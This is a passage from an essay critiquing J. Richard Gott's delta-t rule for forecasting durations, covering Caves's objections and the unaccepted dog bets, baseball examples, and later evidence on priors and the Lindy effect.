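The same pattern appears with the Berlin Wall. A commenter on Crooked Timber imagined someone repeating Gott's forecast every month while the wall stood. It stood for 28 years and three months, so the 95% forecasts made in the first eight and a half months would have failed, those made over almost 27 years after that would have held, and those made from late February 1989 would have failed again. The commenter complained that anyone who relied on the rule would always be surprised by the end.

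The hit rate comes out near 95% even when lifetimes differ, as Caves showed in 2000. Of the things running today that will last 40 weeks in total, 95% are in their middle 38 weeks, and the same share of those that will last 40 years are in their middle 38 years. The share is 95% for every lifetime, so it is also 95% for any mixture of them. In his 2008 paper Caves calls this conclusion trivial, and says Gott's work attracts attention only because Gott goes on to make forecasts for particular things of known age.

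The hit rate of 94.55% for political leaders is therefore what we should expect from almost any pattern of tenures. It would have been about the same if leaders had lost power at a constant rate, or had become more vulnerable with every year in office.

### Steady starts

As Caves explains, the argument works only if things are equally likely to start at any time and how long they last does not depend on when they started.

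Suppose 40 extra plays open in the imaginary city in a single week. Eighty plays are then running and the rule is right for 38 of them, so the hit rate falls to 47.5%. The rate rises to 97.5% when the extra plays are halfway through their runs, then falls back to 47.5% in their last week.

New countries bring many new leaders into office at once, and the break-up of the Soviet Union, Yugoslavia and Czechoslovakia had created about twenty countries in the two years before Gott's test date. Most of their leaders had probably been in office too long for this to matter. Even a leader who had served six months would have had to stay for more than another nineteen and a half years to exceed the upper limit.

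The world's population wasn't steady in 1993 either, because births had risen for decades and people were living longer. Gott still calculated a hit rate of 96% for everyone alive that year. A growing population has relatively more babies and fewer old people, so fewer misses among the old partly offset the extra misses among the young.

### What the age changes

Let *S*(*t*) be the share of all things of some kind that last at least as long as *t*. If one of them has reached age *p*, the chance that it will last at least *Y* times as long again is

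*S*((1 + *Y*)*p*) ÷ *S*(*p*).

In a life table, the number of people who reach 80 divided by the number who reach 40 gives a 40-year-old's chance of living another 40 years. The delta-t rule puts the chance of lasting at least another *Y* times the current age at 1/(1 + *Y*), whatever that age is. That can be true only if *S*(*t*), the share that survives to age *t*, is proportional to 1/*t*, so that it halves whenever *t* doubles. The matching prior for the total lifetime *T* is proportional to 1/*T*², which implies that the yearly risk of ending is inversely proportional to age, falling from 10% at age ten to 1% at age 100.

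Many things don't behave like this. Caves gives the example of an excited atom that decays after 20 minutes on average and doesn't age, so its prospects are the same however long it has already lasted. The rule's odds for such atoms are badly wrong at most ages:

| Age of the atom | Chance that the 95% interval holds | Chance of lasting as long again (50% by the rule) |
|---|---|---|
| 12 seconds | 32% | 99% |
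| 1 minute | 86% | 95% |
| 15 minutes | 98% | 47% |
| 1 hour | 93% | 5% |
| 1 hour 40 minutes | 88% | 0.7% |

If you weight each age by how many atoms have that age at a random moment, the middle column averages exactly 95%, so a tester who pooled all the atoms would find nothing wrong.

The 95% interval can also hide large errors at a single age. Caves compared the rule's forecast for the 123-year-old journal *Nature* with forecasts that assume either a constant risk of closure, which gives an average of 60 more years, or a risk that falls with age more slowly than the rule requires.

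| Assumption | Lasts between 3.15 and 4,800 more years | Lasts another 123 years | Lasts another 492 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delta-t rule | 95% | 50% | 20% |
| Slowly falling risk | 96% | 31% | 3% |
| Constant risk | 95% | 13% | 0.03% |

Someone who scored only the 95% interval could not tell these three apart, even with hundreds of journals of that age. The three differ in their forecasts of long survival.

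### Gott's prior and Caves's

Gott derives the rule from a different prior, the Jeffreys prior, which is proportional to 1/*T*, where *T* is the total lifetime. It makes a lifetime of one to ten years as likely as one of ten to 100 years, and is a common choice when you don't know even the rough size of a quantity. He multiplies it by the chance of observing something at its present age. This chance is also proportional to 1/*T*, because something that lasts twice as long spends half as large a share of its life at any given age. The product is proportional to 1/*T*² for every lifetime longer than the present age, which gives the delta-t rule.

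Caves objects that this leaves out a step. A play that runs for 40 weeks is 40 times as likely to be open on a random day as a play that runs for one week, so finding a play open is evidence that it has a long run. This adds a factor of *T*, the total lifetime, which cancels the factor of 1/*T* for catching the play at its present age. You then learn from the age only that the total lifetime can't be shorter, and you get Gott's rule only if you start with a prior proportional to 1/*T*².

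If lifetimes among all the things that ever start follow 1/*T*², then lifetimes among those running on a random day follow 1/*T*. Monton and Kierland point out that Gott's prior could be read as describing only things that currently exist, in which case it already includes the factor that Caves says is missing. Gott and Caves then get the same forecast from the same algebra.

Caves and Gott still disagree about when to use the delta-t method. Caves would use it only when you can't identify a time scale, such as a human lifetime or the length of a player's career. Gott says he chose the Jeffreys prior because he doesn't know the scale, not because he thinks there isn't one. The prior is a reasonable way to express ignorance, but it can't guarantee that predictions are calibrated at every age, because how long things last doesn't depend on what the forecaster knows.

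### The dog bets

Caves wanted a bet that would be settled within a few years, so he chose dogs. In late 1999 he emailed his physics department at the University of New Mexico to ask about people's pets, and he filed a notarised list of 24 dogs. Six were more than ten years old, and by the delta-t rule each had an even chance of reaching twice its age.

Caves offered Gott a bet on each of the six dogs. Gott would have received $2,000 for every dog that reached twice its age and paid $1,000 for every dog that didn't. If the rule's odds were right, he could expect to gain $3,000 and had only an 11% chance of losing money.

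Gott refused the bet. "I don't do bets," he said in Physics World's *Life, longevity, and a $6000 bet* (2000). He objected that Caves had picked the dogs by age, and he predicted that the 95% interval would prove right for about 95% of all 24 dogs. Caves told Glanz that Gott plainly didn't believe his own rule in the case of the dogs.

In May and June 2008 Caves contacted the owners and learned that all six dogs had died. None could have reached twice its age before December 2009, so he would have won every bet and $6,000. Under Gott's rule, the chance of winning all six was one in 64.

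Gott counts the same dogs as a success. All 24 were still alive on 24 April 2000 and had outlived their lower limits. If no dog beat the record age of 29.4 years, only two puppies, Brandy and Koko, could outlive their upper limits. The final score would therefore be 22, 23 or 24 out of 24 (92%, 96% or 100%).

Both men were right about the dogs. All six old dogs died within the 95% interval, which for an 11-year-old dog runs from about three months to 429 years of further life. But none of them reached twice its age at the time of the prediction, although the rule gave each an even chance of doing so.

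Gott's objection to the sample is fair if the claim is only about the pooled hit rate. But he also writes that the rule should work for your own dog, because "your dog is not likely to be special", and an old dog's age makes it special in the way that matters here. A better defence is that Gott recommends actuarial data wherever they exist, so the delta-t rule isn't needed for dogs.

### Two Chicago baseball teams

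The comparison is closer for baseball, because there is no life table for losing streaks. Even so, assuming that every club had an equal chance did better than the rule on the White Sox, by 26% to 10%.

In June 2008 Caves made the same comparison for the city's other team, the Cubs, who had last won a title in 1908. The delta-t rule gave a 95% chance that their next title would come more than three years later but before 5868, and an even chance that they would go another 99 years without one. If all 30 clubs were equally good, the chance of another 99-year wait would be only 3.5%. Caves thought the rule's forecast unreasonable because players, managers and owners all change in far less than 99 years.

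The Cubs won on 2 November 2016. This was a hit for the 95% interval but a miss for the 50% interval, which didn't begin until about 2041. The rule had given them about an 8% chance of winning by 2016, and the equal-chance method had again given 26%.

Ending the comparison in the year of the win favours whichever method predicts an earlier title. A fairer test compares the probability each method gave to the exact season in which the team won. On that test, the equal-chance probability is still about two and a half times the other method's for the White Sox and about three times for the Cubs, though two teams are a small sample.

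### Whether age tells you anything

Age can still help predict how much longer something will last. Monton and Kierland imagine a visitor to a park of geysers who knows nothing about how long geysers erupt. A clock beside one geyser shows it has been erupting for ten minutes, and a clock beside another shows ten years. The visitor would hardly be surprised if the first stopped now, but would be amazed if the second did. Monton and Kierland conclude that in many circumstances an older process is likely to have a longer future.

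This is a weaker claim than Gott's, since it is only that a greater age means a longer future, with no odds attached. Monton and Kierland accept that the Jeffreys prior is often unsuitable in practice, and that for people past infancy a greater age means a shorter future.

The philosopher Elliott Sober would not go even that far without evidence. In a passage that Monton and Kierland quote, he says that biologists who lack data on how long species last should "go out and get some". For all the visitor knows, most geysers may run for just over ten years. Monton and Kierland reply that data are sometimes unavailable, and that few people would be equally surprised to see each geyser stop. That seems right about the geysers, but Sober's advice works better for plays and politicians, whose dates are easy to find.

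In *Towards a survival analysis for the Copernicans*, the economist John Quiggin, posting as John Q (2007), noted that labour economists estimate how long unemployment lasts using data on people who are still unemployed. One could do the same with a list of running shows, given some assumptions about how often new ones open. Even for a unique case, he would rather consider the specifics than apply Gott's rule. For example, human spaceflight is less likely to end very soon than the rule implies, because space agencies schedule missions years ahead.

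Bostrom makes a similar point in *The Doomsday Argument* with a terrorist who plans to destroy Stonehenge tonight with a truck full of explosives. The terrorist should obviously not use Gott's odds for the monument's survival. Bostrom also argues that, if you could have looked before a thing began or after it ended, finding it in progress is evidence that it lasts a long time. Caves says Gott left this factor out. Bostrom says he had published both objections in 1997, before Caves.

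In the Crooked Timber post, Brian Weatherson tried to show that the rule contradicts itself. Suppose play A has run for 100 weeks and play B for 25. The rule gives B a 50% chance of still being open in 25 weeks. But both plays have also been open together for 25 weeks, so the rule gives a 50% chance that both will still be open in another 25. It follows that if B is still open then, A is certain to be open too, which is absurd.

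Commenters replied that you should apply the rule to each play but not to the pair. If the plays are independent, the chance that both stay open is 80% times 50%, or 40%. That avoids the contradiction, but you then have to know which descriptions of the world the rule applies to.

Testing the pooled hit rate would not reveal the contradiction, which appears only when you use the ages to give odds for particular plays. If you took every pair of plays open on a random day, the 95% interval for how long both stay open would hold for about 95% of the pairs, just as it does for single plays.

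### Evidence from other data

Data on complete lifetimes allow a better test, because one can check the rule's odds at each age. *Optimal Predictions in Everyday Cognition* (Griffiths and Tenenbaum, 2006) found that several everyday quantities follow different patterns. Human lifespans and film running times cluster around an average. Box-office takings and the lengths of poems follow power laws, in which the best guess is a fixed multiple of the amount so far, as it is in the delta-t rule. But the best multiple for box-office takings was about 1.5, while the rule's median forecast uses a multiple of 2.

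The reigns of 126 pharaohs and the terms of 2,150 members of the US House of Representatives fitted a third pattern. In Griffiths and Tenenbaum's model, the best guess for a pharaoh is about six and a half more years, whether he has ruled for one year or for 23. Their model leaves out the factor that Caves insists on. Adding it to the same distribution changes the guess to about 15 more years after one year of rule and nine more after 23. The delta-t rule gives one more year and 23 more, which is wrong in both size and direction.

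The study mainly examined how people make such predictions. Its 350 students mostly gave answers close to the best ones for each kind of quantity, and Gott's single prior did not fit their answers.

In *Apocalypse When?* (2009), the physicist Willard Wells supports a formula for human survival with statistics on business firms and stage productions, including lists of productions running on specified dates. Such lists can show whether Gott's date was unusual, but they have the same weakness as his test unless the shows are sorted by age. When Wells spoke in San Diego, a computer science student objected that "millions of other data sets" would have contradicted him, according to Popescu (2009), in *Apocalypse When?*. The number is an exaggeration, but the data on dogs and pharaohs do contradict him.

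The best explanation of why the rule might work for some things of known age comes from research on the Lindy effect, the tendency of older things to last longer. Ord (2023), in *The Lindy Effect*, shows that the things themselves need not become any sturdier. Suppose each thing has its own constant risk of ending, and these risks are spread evenly between zero and some maximum *K*. The share that survives to time *t* is then

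*S*(*t*) = (1 − e^(−*Kt*)) ÷ *Kt*,

which soon becomes almost exactly 1/*Kt*. This is the curve that the delta-t rule needs. The fragile things end early and the sturdy ones remain, so a thing that has lasted a long time is probably one of the sturdy ones.

New York shows could easily be such a mixture, with many quick flops and a few hits. But Ord also finds that the effect fades at great ages if every member of the group has at least some minimum risk, and that it disappears if the risk grows exponentially with age, as it does for people in later life.

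Later work has mostly assumed the Lindy effect or tested only its direction. *Technosignatures longevity and Lindy's law* (2024) uses it to model how long alien technology might stay detectable, which nobody can check yet. *Not All Memories Age the Same* (2026) measured how quickly stored facts go out of date. In all six groups of Wikipedia facts, the older a fact was, the less likely it was to be replaced. The risk fell with age slightly less steeply than the delta-t rule requires.

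The same held for nine of ten groups of medical records. These records are weaker evidence about the real world because they came from Synthea, a program that generates imaginary patients. The exception was chemotherapy drugs, which doctors give on a fixed schedule, so the longer a patient had been on one, the sooner the treatment was likely to end.
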